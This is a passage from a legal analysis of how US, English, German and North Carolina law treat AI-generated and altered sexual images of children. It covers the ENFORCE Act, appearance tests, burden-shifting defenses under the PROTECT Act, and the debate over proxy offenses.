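One part of the bill concerns altered images of real children. Currently, a person who makes such an image with intent to distribute it, or who distributes it, faces a specific charge that carries up to 15 years in prison and no minimum. The bill would remove the requirement of intent to distribute and set the range at five to 20 years. Someone who makes an altered image and never shows it to anybody can already be charged with possession, which has no minimum sentence, so the main effect for that person would be a five-year mandatory minimum.

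The other part would attach more consequences to the obscenity offense:

- Prosecutors could bring charges at any time, with no limitation period.
- People convicted would have to register as sex offenders and would face at least five years of supervision after prison.
- Judges would start from a presumption that a person accused of producing, distributing or receiving the images should stay in jail before trial. The presumption would not apply to simple possession.
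- The government or the court would keep control of the images during the case, as they do with images of real abuse.

None of these changes depends on AI or on realism. They would apply to a person convicted over an obscene drawing as well.

Supporters often overstate what the bill would do. On the website of one House sponsor, Rep. Ann Wagner, the head of the National Children's Alliance writes that it ensures AI-generated images "are treated and prosecuted as CSAM." Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025) states that offenders will face the same statutory penalties whichever kind of image they made. Under the bill, wholly synthetic images would still be charged as obscenity, for which the prison terms already match those for CSAM. Thorn more accurately lists registration, detention and supervision among the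 differences that remain.

The bill also would not restore the government's power to punish possession at home, because the Seventh Circuit limited that power in *Anderegg* on constitutional grounds and a statute cannot override that ruling.

The ENFORCE Act had not become law by mid-2026. In June, the *ENFORCE Act* page on the tracking site Congress Docket showed no action on the Senate bill since December 17, 2025. In July, PolicySoup's *ENFORCE Act* page still listed the House version in the Judiciary Committee. Both versions will lapse if Congress passes neither before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

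### North Carolina's broader law

North Carolina went further than Congress in 2024. According to the UNC School of Government, the legislature copied the federal obscenity offense and made possession a felony as well as production and distribution. Like the federal offense, the state's version doesn't require an actual minor. The legislature also extended the definition of "material" in the state's ordinary laws on the sexual exploitation of minors to computer-generated depictions, including those made with AI. Those laws don't require the material to be obscene or look realistic. Read literally, they could make it a crime to possess a stylized AI picture that federal prosecutors could prosecute only by proving it obscene.

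Defendants have a good argument against the literal reading. In 1986 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the exploitation laws after reading "minor" to mean a live person under 18, and the legislature kept that word. A court could hold that the new definition only confirms that digital images of real children are covered. The UNC School of Government expects First Amendment challenges and advises prosecutors to charge exploitation instead of obscenity if they can show that the minor is real. It reports no ruling on the 2024 changes. Gray had warned states three years earlier not to ban wholly synthetic images, because the link between those images and the abuse of children was too weak to justify a ban.

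### An adult who looks young

If a 19-year-old actor in a digital video looks 15, an ordinary viewer would conclude that the video shows an actual minor. The video therefore fits the American definition, and the accused has to prove the actor's age. A film company that made the video should have the actor's records, but a viewer who downloaded it probably does not.

In England, prosecutors who charge the video as a photograph must show that the actor was under 18. They can't, so the video would be legal. But a generated picture of an imaginary person with the same face and body would be illegal, because it only has to give the impression of showing a child.

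A wholly synthetic person has no actual age, so a jury can only decide how old the figure looks, and people will disagree about one who could be 17 or 20. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt should protect the accused in close cases, since a juror who is unsure how old the figure would look to an ordinary viewer must vote to acquit. An appearance test therefore works best for images of clearly young children, and sensible prosecutors will bring charges only in those cases.

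### A stylized image that one juror finds realistic

Due process requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids and to limit the discretion of those who enforce it. Leahy, Biden and Feingold thought the 2003 draft might be too vague, mainly because it required "actual" sexual conduct even in pictures where no one had engaged in any. They suggested requiring "graphic" conduct instead, meaning conduct that a viewer can plainly see, and the final statute uses that word.

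The word "indistinguishable" covers photographs and excludes drawings, but it is unclear whether it covers a three-dimensional computer figure with realistic skin and oversized eyes. Federal jurors must be unanimous, so one juror who finds the figure realistic is not enough to convict. But when the accused opened the file, he had to guess whether the law covered it. In England he would also have had to guess what sentence he faced, because the offense that applies depends on how realistic the image is.

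Defenders of the test can answer that criminal law often relies on what an ordinary person would think. People go to prison for obscenity, for example, which depends on community standards. The comparison is fair, but researchers can measure whether ordinary people think a picture looks real, and in Pavão's experiment web users did little better than chance on images he had picked for difficulty. If 55% of viewers take a picture for a photograph, it is unclear whether "an ordinary person" does. No statute sets a threshold, and a defendant who commissioned a survey would still need a judge to admit it.

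Labels make this worse, because many viewers who see "made with AI" printed across a lifelike image will conclude that the child is not real, and the image might then fall outside the wording of the American definition. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered a related case, a label stating that no real minor was involved, and insisted that it would be no defense, because offenders would otherwise put false labels on images of real abuse. However, the committee was discussing what the accused believed, not what an ordinary viewer would conclude. The English definition avoids the difficulty, since an image with a caption can still look like a photograph.

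### A real photograph filtered to look generated

The Senate Judiciary Committee worried that offenders would alter photographs of real abuse to make them look computer-generated, which was already inexpensive in 2003. An appearance test does not solve this problem, because an ordinary viewer would not conclude that a successfully altered picture shows an actual minor, and the "indistinguishable" definition would not apply. The picture is still illegal because a real child was used to make it, but prosecutors have to prove that, as they did before 2003. They might do so by finding the original file or recognizing the child. If they can't, they can bring obscenity charges. In Germany, without that proof, possessing a picture that looked plainly fictional might not be illegal at all.

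English prosecutors have more options. Peters quotes the Crown Prosecution Service as warning that "Technology exists to alter photographs to appear AI-generated" and that the law applies equally to both kinds of image. This is true as long as the result still looks like a photograph. If the alteration makes it look like a cartoon, prosecutors need to either show that it derives from a photograph, as they did in Nelson's case, or charge the lesser offense.

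So a legislature that adopts an appearance test has to keep an offense based on reality alongside it.

### What happens as generators improve

When Congress wrote the "indistinguishable" test, almost all the images that met it were photographs. Generators can now produce lifelike images by default, so the test covers nearly any synthetic image of this kind made in a photographic style. If 600 of the 1,000 lifelike images in a seizure are synthetic, most of the images covered by the offense depict no real person. The synthetic share in real cases is probably still much lower, since NCMEC staff have classified only a small fraction of reported files as AI-generated, though they must have missed some.

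Whether the spread of synthetic images weakens or strengthens the case for this test depends on why the legislature adopted it. If the reason was proof, as in Germany, the case weakens, because the state punishes more people whose images show no real child in order to convict those whose images do. If the reason was the harm the images do when they circulate, as in the treaty's commentary, the case strengthens, because more images can cause that harm. A legislature that relies on both reasons should say which one justifies the sentence for someone whose image is known to be synthetic.

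Equal sentences may also affect which kind of image offenders make or collect. Leahy, Biden and Feingold suggested that some producers might stop using children if the law punished images of real children more severely than generated ones. The committee had already rejected the premise, finding that people record abuse they would have committed anyway. That seems right for people who abuse children themselves, but it is less convincing for collectors who could obtain either kind of image, because equal sentences give them no legal reason to choose the generated ones.

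Growing skepticism among viewers could push the category in the opposite direction. The American test depends on what an ordinary person would conclude, and people who know that anyone can generate a picture may stop concluding that any picture is real. Tan and colleagues found that lay adults already rejected many genuine photographs of everyday objects. A skeptical viewer may be unable to tell two images apart and still not conclude that either shows an actual child. Under the statute's definition, neither image would then be "indistinguishable" from a photograph of a child, even if one of them is a real photograph of a child. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the test as a comparison between images, as the word "indistinguishable" suggests, but Congress defined the word by what a viewer would conclude.

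## Presumptions and defenses that shift the burden of proof

A legislature can keep an element that is hard to prove and require the accused to disprove it. This is a middle course between requiring prosecutors to prove that the child in an image is real and making that question irrelevant. Congress took this approach to "indistinguishable" images in the PROTECT Act of 2003.

The effect of a presumption or defense depends on whether the accused has the *burden of persuasion*, which means convincing the jury, or only the *burden of production*, which means putting forward some evidence. Suppose the law presumes that an umbrella carried out of a restaurant belongs to somebody else. If the diner has the burden of persuasion, she must convince the jurors that it is probably hers, and they must convict her if they cannot decide. If she has only the burden of production, she can testify that she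 bought it last week, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not hers.

### The defense Congress wrote

Section 2252A(c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lets a defendant avoid conviction by showing either that the people in the image were real and were all adults at the time, or that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. The defense applies to charges of transporting, receiving, distributing, reproducing, selling and possessing child pornography. The 1996 version did not cover possession or computer-made images, so a defendant could be convicted even after proving that no child was involved. Justice Kennedy called that version incomplete in *Free Speech Coalition*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Report 108-2* describes its replacement as "absolute."

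The accused must tell the court and the prosecution at least 14 days before trial that he will use the defense and what expert evidence he will rely on. If he misses the deadline, he loses the defense except in extraordinary circumstances. Congress also barred the accused from arguing that no minor was used if the prosecution "involves" an altered image of an identifiable child. This makes sense for the altered image, since the child in it is real. But if one of 50 images was altered, the rule, read literally, could deny him the defense for the other 49 as well, though a court would probably not read it that way.

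Another part of the section lets the government keep a child's name and other identifying details from the jury. If the government asks, the judge must also tell jurors not to infer anything from the missing details when they decide whether the child is real. The rule protects victims, and it does little harm to defendants when prosecutors must prove that the child is real. It hurts a defendant more when he must prove that the child is not real, because he can't point to the missing name as evidence.

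### What Congress found in 2003

Congress gave its reasons in 15 findings in *108th Congress Public Law 21*. It conceded that there was "no substantial evidence" that anyone had made the images then in circulation without abusing real children. It also shared the Senate Judiciary Committee's view that realistic images made without such abuse would stay too expensive to produce.

Congress worried more about jurors' doubts than about synthetic images. It found that almost every defendant now claimed his images could be synthetic, that some had succeeded, and that each case took far more resources than before. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled against the 1996 provisions in 1999. Since then, prosecutors there had generally brought only cases in which they could identify the child or the origin of the image. Congress wrote that the "mere prospect"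 of synthetic-image technology threatened to create a reasonable doubt in every case involving computer images.

The defense looks almost harmless if nobody is making synthetic images, because no one can be wrongly convicted over an image that does not exist. Even Slocum, who thinks the provision is unconstitutional, finds it hard to say whose speech a ban on nonexistent images would discourage. But Congress also found that the technology would soon exist, if it did not already. Because Congress put no time limit on the defense, the rule still applies even though the main fact behind it is out of date.

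Congress found that an image seized from a collector is rarely a first copy. It has usually passed from one trafficker to another, often changing format on the way, so even an expert may be unable to say whether it shows a real child. Congress offered this as a reason to relieve prosecutors of the burden of proof, but it also undermines the defense, because the accused has the same degraded file and usually less money for experts.

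### The Supreme Court's limits

*In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. New York law allowed the judge to find against him if his guilt was more likely than not. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime. The decision left open which facts those are and whether a legislature can reduce their number.

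In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the Court struck down a Maine rule on proving murder, which required malice. Once prosecutors had proved an intentional and unlawful killing, the law presumed malice unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion on sudden provocation. Slocum notes that the Court was not persuaded by the difficulty of disproving a claim of passion, or by the fact that a defendant knows his own intent best. Congress relied on a similar argument about difficulty in 2003.

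The U.S. Supreme Court's *Patterson v. New York* (1977) reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. Gordon Patterson borrowed a rifle, saw his estranged wife through a window with her former fiancé, and shot the man twice in the head. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, without mentioning malice. A defendant could reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. Justice Byron White, writing for five justices, found this constitutional. The prosecution had proved every element of murder, and the defense did not contradict any of them. Because New York did not have to recognize the emotional disturbance defense at all, it could limit the defense to defendants who proved it.

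The three dissenting justices reasonably objected that the outcome now depended on how a legislature worded its statute. White accepted that there were constitutional limits but did not say precisely where they lay. Ten years later, in *Martin v. Ohio* (1987), the Court allowed Ohio to make a woman accused of murdering her husband prove that she had acted in self-defense.

A judge's instruction about a presumption can shift the burden in the same way. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the accused admitted killing a woman but denied the purpose or knowledge that the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because jurors could have thought that they had to find intent, or that the accused had to disprove it.

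*County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, decided the same month, concerned a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl. Police saw two large handguns in the girl's open handbag. Under New York law, a gun in a car was evidence that everyone in the car possessed it. The Court upheld the men's convictions because the jurors had been free to reject the inference and the facts made it reasonable. It indicated that if jurors must follow a presumption, or if an inference is the only evidence of guilt, the proven fact must establish the presumed one beyond reasonable doubt.

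Applied to abuse images, these decisions and later ones lead to the positions below.

| What jurors hear if they find that an image looks like a photograph of a child | Burden on the accused | Position in the Supreme Court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They may conclude that the child is real | None | Allowed if the inference is rational in the case |
| They must conclude it unless there is some evidence against it | Production | Undecided, and lower courts disagree |
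| They must conclude it unless the accused persuades them otherwise | Persuasion | Unconstitutional |
| They must conclude it whatever the accused shows | No chance to answer | Unconstitutional |

Even the mildest version may be doubtful when the law restricts speech. In *Virginia v. Black*, decided three weeks before the PROTECT Act became law, the Court considered a Virginia provision that let jurors treat burning a cross as evidence of an intent to intimidate. Four justices objected that it allowed a conviction whenever the accused put on no defense, and three others also criticized it. Slocum suggests that the inference may have been too weak because people burn crosses for different reasons. If so, a better-founded presumption could survive in a speech case.

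### Whether a smaller step is always allowed

*Patterson* suggests an argument for the PROTECT Act's defense. If a legislature is free to drop an element of a crime, it should also be free to make the accused disprove that element, which is better for him than dropping it. New York could have treated every intentional killing as murder, so Patterson was no worse off for having a defense that he could not prove.

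This works only if the legislature could have dropped the element. *Free Speech Coalition* does not let Congress ban realistic images that are neither obscene nor connected to a real child. The definition of an "indistinguishable" image leaves out the existence of a real child, but the First Amendment still requires it. Slocum points out that the result would otherwise be strange, because Congress could shift the burden on an element the Constitution required but not on one Congress had chosen to include. A legislature could then forbid all criticism of senators and offer a defense to critics who prove they told the truth.

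The Supreme Court rejected a similar shift in the burden of proof in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California required veterans who wanted a property-tax exemption to show that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court held that the state had to carry the burden, because people who are unsure of proving their case will avoid lawful speech that is close to unlawful. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about a law on sexual material online, Justice Kennedy similarly wrote that speakers protected only by an affirmative defense may censor themselves "rather than risk the perils of trial."

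Some precedent supports the defense. *Martin* lets a state make defendants prove self-defense, even though a state that did not recognize self-defense in homicide cases would face serious constitutional objections. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment entitles people accused of producing CSAM to argue that they were mistaken about a performer's age, but that they must prove the mistake. Slocum thinks this decision was wrong because it makes defendants bear the burden of proof on a defense the Constitution requires.

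*Free Speech Coalition* did not decide whether a law may require a speaker to prove that his speech is lawful. Kennedy wrote that such a requirement raises "serious constitutional difficulties," but he did not have to resolve the question because the defense in the 1996 law was inadequate anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child*, the only possible means the Court explicitly left open was a ban with a fuller defense, available to anyone who proves that no real child was used, though the Court did not say this would be constitutional.

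Congress can punish people who make or distribute obscene images of children whether or not the child exists, so for these images it could take the smaller step of offering a lower sentence to defendants who prove that no real child was involved. That would be more lenient than the present obscenity offense, which carries the same prison terms whether or not the child is real.

### The European position

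The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions more readily than the US Supreme Court, but it considers their effect on the accused. Amosi Salabiaku went to an airport near Paris to collect a parcel of food he was expecting from Africa, and left with a padlocked trunk containing ten kilograms of cannabis hidden under food. An appeals court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the charge of importing drugs but upheld his conviction for a customs offense, because the customs code made anyone in possession of smuggled goods liable.

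In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the presumption of innocence. It said that every legal system uses presumptions, and that states must keep them "within reasonable limits," taking account of what is at stake and of the accused's ability to defend himself. The French courts had examined the evidence rather than applying the presumption against him automatically, and could have acquitted Salabiaku if something beyond his control had made it impossible for him to know what he was carrying.

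Salabiaku was fined for the customs offense. A presumption that sent a man to prison for years over a file whose origin he could not trace would be much harder to defend. Britain's highest court took a similar view of a serious charge in *R v Lambert* (2001), which concerned a man with cocaine in his bag. The statute seemed to require him to prove that he did not know what the bag contained. Most of the judges thought courts should read the statute as requiring him only to offer some evidence of this, in order to respect the presumption of innocence.

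England and Germany have not needed such a presumption for realistic abuse images because neither country requires prosecutors to prove that the child is real. The European test would matter more to a country that made a real child an element of the offense and then wanted a presumption to help prove it.

### Slocum's alternative

If the First Amendment requires a real child for a conviction, then under *Mullaney* the government cannot make the accused persuade a jury that no real child was involved. Slocum considers whether a court could uphold the PROTECT Act by reading it to shift only the burden of production. The wording allows this because section 2252A(c) sets no standard of proof, whereas the Act's sex tourism provision requires the accused to prove a mistake about age by a preponderance of the evidence. A Minnesota court had upheld a state law on abuse images in this way in *State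 v. Myrland* (2002), holding that the accused only had to put the performer's age in dispute.

Slocum thinks that even the lighter burden, the burden of production, is probably unconstitutional, though he is less sure. If the accused offers no evidence, he can be convicted even though neither side has presented any on whether the child is real. The judge has also in effect decided an element that belongs to the jury. Other scholars consider a burden of production harmless because it only saves prosecutors from disproving possibilities that nobody has raised.

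The difficulty in cases about synthetic images today is deciding what evidence the accused must produce. If showing that generators can make such images is enough, every defendant can do so in a few minutes, and the rule barely helps prosecutors. If the accused needs evidence about the particular image, a defendant who downloaded it from a stranger will usually have none.

Slocum instead proposed a presumption, under which judges would tell jurors they may conclude that a child is real if the image looks like a picture of a real child. Most appeals courts already let juries reason this way, but he thought an instruction would help prevent acquittals based on flimsy claims. He also thought Congress might be able to go further and require jurors to reach that conclusion unless the accused offered evidence against it.

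Relying on Congress's findings, Slocum judged in 2004 that it seemed true beyond reasonable doubt that a child who looked real in an image was real. He warned that if synthetic images flooded the market, there would be no basis for that conclusion, and even instructing jurors that they may, but need not, draw it might become unconstitutional.

### What appearance proves as synthetic images spread

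If 95% of the realistic images in circulation show real children, a juror who knows only that an image looks real should think it 95% likely that the child exists. If the share falls to 20%, the juror's estimate should fall to 20% too.

A detector raises the probability that an image is real, but not back to what it was when few images were synthetic. For example, a detector might label 90% of real images as real and wrongly label 10% of synthetic ones as real. If 950 of 1,000 images are real, it labels 855 real images and five synthetic ones as real, so an image with that label is about 99.4% likely to be real. If only 200 are real, it labels 180 real images and 80 synthetic ones as real, so the probability is about 69%.

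| Share of realistic images that are real | Chance that one is real, from its appearance | Chance if the detector also labels it real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 69% |

This hypothetical detector is more useful to a prosecutor than the best one Yu and colleagues tested. At the tested detector's error rates, an image that passed would be only about 38% likely to be real in the second case. The true share of real images is probably still well above 20%, but nobody has measured it, and it presumably differs between a collection from 2010 and one from last month.

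Having more images seems to help the prosecution. Suppose police find 20 realistic images on a man's laptop, each with an independent 20% chance of being real. The chance that all 20 are synthetic is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so there is about a 98.8% chance that at least one shows a real child, and possessing one is a crime. But the prosecutor still cannot point to any single image that is more than 20% likely to be real.

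The images are unlikely to be independent, however. People often download files in batches, and a whole batch may come from the same person or generator. If the 20 images are either all real or all synthetic, the chance that at least one is real is still 20%. If they come from four unrelated batches of five, each all real or all synthetic, the chance is about 59%. A juror would have to know where the files came from to choose between these figures, and the prosecution lacks that information.

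A Los Angeles prosecutor made this error in *People v. Collins* (1968). He assigned probabilities to a robber's blond ponytail, her companion's beard, their partly yellow car and other features, multiplied them, and told jurors that there was one chance in 12 million that another couple would match. The California Supreme Court threw out the conviction, partly because the prosecutor had no evidence for the probabilities or that the features were independent.

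Courts also resist convicting on statistics alone, even when the arithmetic is sound. If 1,000 men each had one realistic image and 95% of such images were real, a jury that convicted on appearance would convict all of them, including about 50 whose images show no real child. The evidence against those 50 would be as strong as the evidence against the others. A witness who says she recognizes the child would probably not have recognized an invented one, whereas the 95% figure is the same whether or not the child exists. That figure also depends on which images are counted, such as all those online or only those on the site the man used.

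The usual reply is that all evidence is uncertain, and that juries convict on eyewitness testimony that may be wrong more than 5% of the time. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks statistics are worthless. The appeals courts that let jurors decide from the pictures alone whether they were real also relied on statistics, though they didn't say so, because they assumed that nearly all realistic images were photographs. That inference was reasonable when the share of photographs was so high, but it gets weaker as the share falls, even if judges call it common sense.

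### Who can know where an image came from

A footnote in *Patterson* quotes an older test for shifting the burden of proof, from *Morrison v. California* (1934). The test was whether there was a "manifest disparity in convenience of proof and opportunity for knowledge." California had barred immigrants who could not become citizens from holding land. Once the state had shown that a man held land and belonged to a race barred from citizenship, it could make him prove that he was a citizen. White wrote that *Morrison* could no longer justify shifting the burden on a fact that is part of the crime, but the test is still a good way to judge whether a shift is fair.

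The maker of an image usually knows how he made it. He may have the prompts, the project files or an account with the company that runs the generator, just as a film producer has records of the actors' ages. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in 1988 that producers can find out how old their performers are. But a maker who uses the PROTECT Act's defense by showing that he generated the image himself gives prosecutors evidence that he produced it. If the image is obscene, they can charge him with producing it instead.

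A man who downloaded an image knows where he found it and perhaps the file name, but Kennedy wrote in 2002 that he may be unable to find out who the actors were, or whether there were any. Kennedy added that if proof is difficult for the government, it will be at least as difficult for an innocent possessor. The government is better placed because it has collections of images of known victims and, as Slocum points out, can gather more without fear of prosecution. A defendant who searched for the original file to prove his case could be committing another crime.

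Congress could make the rule fairer by shifting the burden only after prosecutors prove that the defendant made the image. But prosecutors who can prove that often have the devices, accounts or messages that show how the defendant made it, as they did with Anderegg. They need the shifted burden mainly against people who got their files from strangers, who are the least able to show where an image came from.

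## Proxy offenses and the charge of overcriminalization

A legislature can also drop the real-child element and allow no defense based on it. A man who downloaded a realistic image from a stranger is then guilty whether or not the child exists, so he has no reason to show where the image came from. Critics call this *overcriminalization*, the use of criminal law against conduct that does not deserve it, or more harshly than the conduct deserves. In their view, a ban on realistic images punishes people for having something that merely resembles a record of abuse. Legislatures have banned other things for similar reasons, including crowbars and mammoth tusks, and scholars have long debated when such bans are fair.

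### What makes an offense a proxy

A *proxy offense* punishes conduct mainly to target a different wrong that is harder to prove. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which the conduct must be harmless or not wrongful in itself, and society must have no reason to discourage it except to reduce some other harm.

The US law on reporting cash is an example of a proxy offense. Anyone may take any amount of money out of the country, but a traveler with more than $10,000 must report it, and willfully failing to do so can bring up to five years in prison. Carrying unreported cash does not itself hurt anyone. Congress requires the report because drug dealers and money launderers often move cash across borders, and prosecutors can prove how much cash someone carried more easily than how they earned it.

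Such offenses are old. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, listed several from the law of his time and called them "presumed offences." Removing the marks from shipwrecked goods, for example, was a serious crime because whoever did it was probably stealing them. Bentham thought Parliament created these offenses because it feared that lenient juries would not treat the conduct as proof of the real crime.

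A proxy offense bans conduct that is neither harmful nor dangerous in itself, because the person doing it may be involved in a crime. For example, a state may ban carrying a crowbar in the trunk of a car because the owner may be a burglar. Proxy offenses are easy to confuse with other offenses that don't require harm. A man who pries open a window in order to steal is guilty of attempted burglary because he means to commit the real crime and has started on it. Drunk driving is an endangerment offense because it is dangerous in itself, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anybody. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a 17-year-old who looks 25 may be strictly liable, meaning that the prosecution need not prove she knew his age, but the sale is still the conduct the law is meant to stop.

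Bystranowski and Mungan sort proxy offenses by how the banned conduct relates to the wrong that the legislature wants to reach.

| Relation to the target wrong | Example | Target wrong | How the ban helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually comes before it | Possessing burglar's tools | Burglary | Police can step in early, and burglars find it harder to work |
| Usually comes after it | Moving undeclared cash abroad | Crimes that earn the cash | Criminals find it harder to use their money |
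| Is the same wrong with an element removed | An official accepting a gift | Bribery, in which the gift buys a favor | Prosecutors need not prove the exchange |

A ban on realistic images works like the rule on gifts. It is close to the offense of possessing an image of a real child's abuse, without the requirement that the child exist. Bystranowski and Mungan observe that removing an element only makes the state's case easier to prove, whereas banning burglar's tools can also prevent burglaries. Supporters who worry that offenders will use synthetic images to groom children treat the images more like burglar's tools.

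Michael Moore, a legal philosopher whose work Bystranowski and Mungan discuss, objects that a proxy offense is either unnecessary or unfair. If the easily proved fact makes the real crime practically certain, prosecutors can use it as evidence of that crime. If it doesn't, the proxy lets them convict someone whose guilt of the real crime is in doubt. For realistic images, a ban based on appearance is largely unnecessary while appearance is good proof that a child is real. The ban adds a great deal only once appearance becomes poor proof, and Moore's charge of unfairness then applies.

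The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. made a similar distinction in *Benton v. United States* (1956). Police had found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and other tools in a man's car, and a statute made him guilty unless he could satisfactorily explain why he had them. Judge David Bazelon found the statute unconstitutional because such tools have many lawful uses. He thought a presumption of guilt might be acceptable for things like opium or lottery tickets, which experience showed people generally had for illegal purposes.

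### One thousand possessors

Suppose police find realistic sexual images of children on computers belonging to 1,000 people. Unknown to the police, 300 of these people have images of real abuse and 700 have only synthetic ones. If the offense requires a real child, and prosecutors can prove that the child was real in 40% of the 300 cases, they convict 120 people. The other 180 people with images of real abuse go free, as do the 700 with only synthetic images.

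The legislature then replaces the offense with one that requires only that the content look real. Prosecutors now convict 95% of defendants, and the other 5% avoid conviction for unrelated reasons, such as doubt about who used the computer.

| | Possessors | Convicted if a real child is required | Convicted if a realistic appearance is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have images of real abuse | 300 | 120 | 285 |
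| Have only synthetic images | 700 | 0 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 950 |

The new offense convicts 165 more people who have images of real abuse. It also convicts 665 people who have none. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the 665 did nothing wrong, the new offense punishes about four innocent people for each additional guilty person it convicts, and no legislature should accept that.

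But if possessing a realistic synthetic image is wrong, perhaps because of what such images do once they circulate, then the 665 are guilty too, and the old offense let 880 guilty people go while the new one lets 50 go. The figures in the table are the same whether or not possession is wrong. Nobody can tell from the difficulty of proof whether the ban is fair, because that depends on whether those 665 people committed a wrong of their own.

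The proportions matter more if people who possess only synthetic images have done nothing wrong. Congress believed in 2003 that almost all realistic images showed real children. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 possessors had purely synthetic collections. With the same conviction rates of 40% and 95%, the old offense would convict 392 people and the new one 950, of whom 19 would have no image of a real child. Legislators might reluctantly accept 19 wrongful convictions to reach another 539 guilty people, much as they accept that every criminal justice system makes some mistakes. The case for the new offense is weaker if prosecutors can usually prove that a child is real. If they could do so in 85% of the original 300 cases, they would convict 255 people under the old offense. The new offense would add only 30 guilty people, along with the same 665 people who had no image of a real child. The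 published cases suggest that federal prosecutors succeed far more often than 40% of the time, at least in the cases they choose to bring.

A legislature could keep both offenses and give the new one a lower sentence. Prosecutors would convict 120 people of the graver offense and 830 of the lesser one, and about 165 of the 830 would have images of real abuse. Doron Teichman, a law professor, argues that criminal law often works this way, giving lighter sentences where the evidence of the main wrong is weaker. If the graver offense carried five years, the lesser one might carry one year, to match the one-in-five chance that a defendant had real images. The 165 would then serve four years too few, and the other 665 would each serve a year because they might have had real images, though they did not. Ordinarily a defendant who is 20% likely to be guilty is acquitted. If having synthetic images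 deserves a year in prison in itself, the sentence is fair to the 665, but the offense is then not a proxy for having real ones.

### Whether disobeying the ban is a wrong

In *Beyond the Special Part*, the legal philosophers Kimberly Ferzan and Larry Alexander (2010) propose replacing the long lists of offenses in criminal codes with one standard, under which people deserve punishment only when they themselves show "insufficient concern for others" by risking harm to them without a good enough reason. That standard is vague, and one reason to have proxy offenses is that people can know from a precise rule, such as a speed limit, what is forbidden.

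Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, reply that there are other remedies for vagueness, and that proxy offenses have problems of their own. The punishment may not match what the person deserves, because a safe driver and a dangerous one break the same speed limit. People can break a rule they have never heard of while taking care not to hurt anybody, and the state can punish them several times for a single act. Alexander and Ferzan also reject the comparison with preventive measures such as walls and speed bumps, because these do not condemn or imprison anyone.

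Ferzan (2013) argues in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* that even if legislators cannot write a rule that covers only the guilty, the state is not entitled to punish people it knows to be outside the rule's purpose. Lowering the burden of proof would also convict more guilty people, but few would accept that as a reason to lower it. Her argument is strongest in a case like *Anderegg*, where the government knew that the images showed no actual child, so the difficulty of proof gave it no reason to punish Anderegg himself.

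Youngjae Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, defends some punishment for conduct that is wrong only because the law forbids it. Lee, a law professor at Fordham University, divides an offender's culpability into two parts:

C<sub>t</sub> = C<sub>a</sub> + C<sub>d</sub>

C<sub>a</sub> is the culpability of the act itself, such as driving dangerously, C<sub>d</sub> is the culpability of knowingly disobeying the law, and C<sub>t</sub> is the total. A driver who knowingly breaks the speed limit on an empty road, reasonably believing he is safe, has a C<sub>a</sub> close to zero, but his C<sub>d</sub> may be higher.

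Lee's account of why disobedience is wrong starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that people have a duty to support just institutions. Lee doesn't think this makes every breach of the law wrong. Following Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, he would ask whether each rule serves the common good efficiently and without unreasonable burdens on those who must obey it.

Lee therefore considers Alexander and Ferzan's rejection of proxy offenses incomplete, because they have to say when the state may ask people to give up harmless conduct to help it enforce other laws, and that requires a theory of what citizens owe the state. Ferzan comes close to accepting this. She thinks a man who runs a red light at noon, with nobody in sight, does no wrong. But she allows that a skilled driver who passes other cars at 100 miles an hour may undermine the speed limit for everyone, even if he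 endangers nobody.

A ban on realistic images does fairly well under Lee's test. The burden is light, since people can obey by not keeping lifelike sexual images of children, which few would call a serious sacrifice. If the ban helps police find abused children, citizens probably ought to comply. In the United States, *Free Speech Coalition* may still prevent the state from imposing such a ban.

The test does much less to justify the sentences. If the 665 people with synthetic images did nothing wrong except disobey, they deserve roughly what a traveler deserves for not reporting legally earned cash. Some of them may not have known about the ban, and Lee says that people who unknowingly break a law are not disobeying it. He also worries that two people convicted of the same offense carry the same label, even if one is much more culpable. An employer or neighbor who learns that somebody was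 convicted of possessing child pornography will take it to mean that the person viewed the abuse of a child.

The Supreme Court considered the punishment for a proxy offense in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 that he had not reported. The money was legal, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government sought to confiscate all of it. The Court held that this would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine, because his crime was only a failure to report and he was not a money launderer, drug trafficker or tax evader, the kinds of criminal the law was meant to catch.

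Under that principle, someone who had only synthetic images would be sentenced for synthetic images. But the principle comes from the constitutional rule on fines, and the Court rarely interferes with the length of prison terms. Hessick writes in *Disentangling Child Pornography from Child Sex Abuse* that the justices have "essentially abdicated" review of sentence length.

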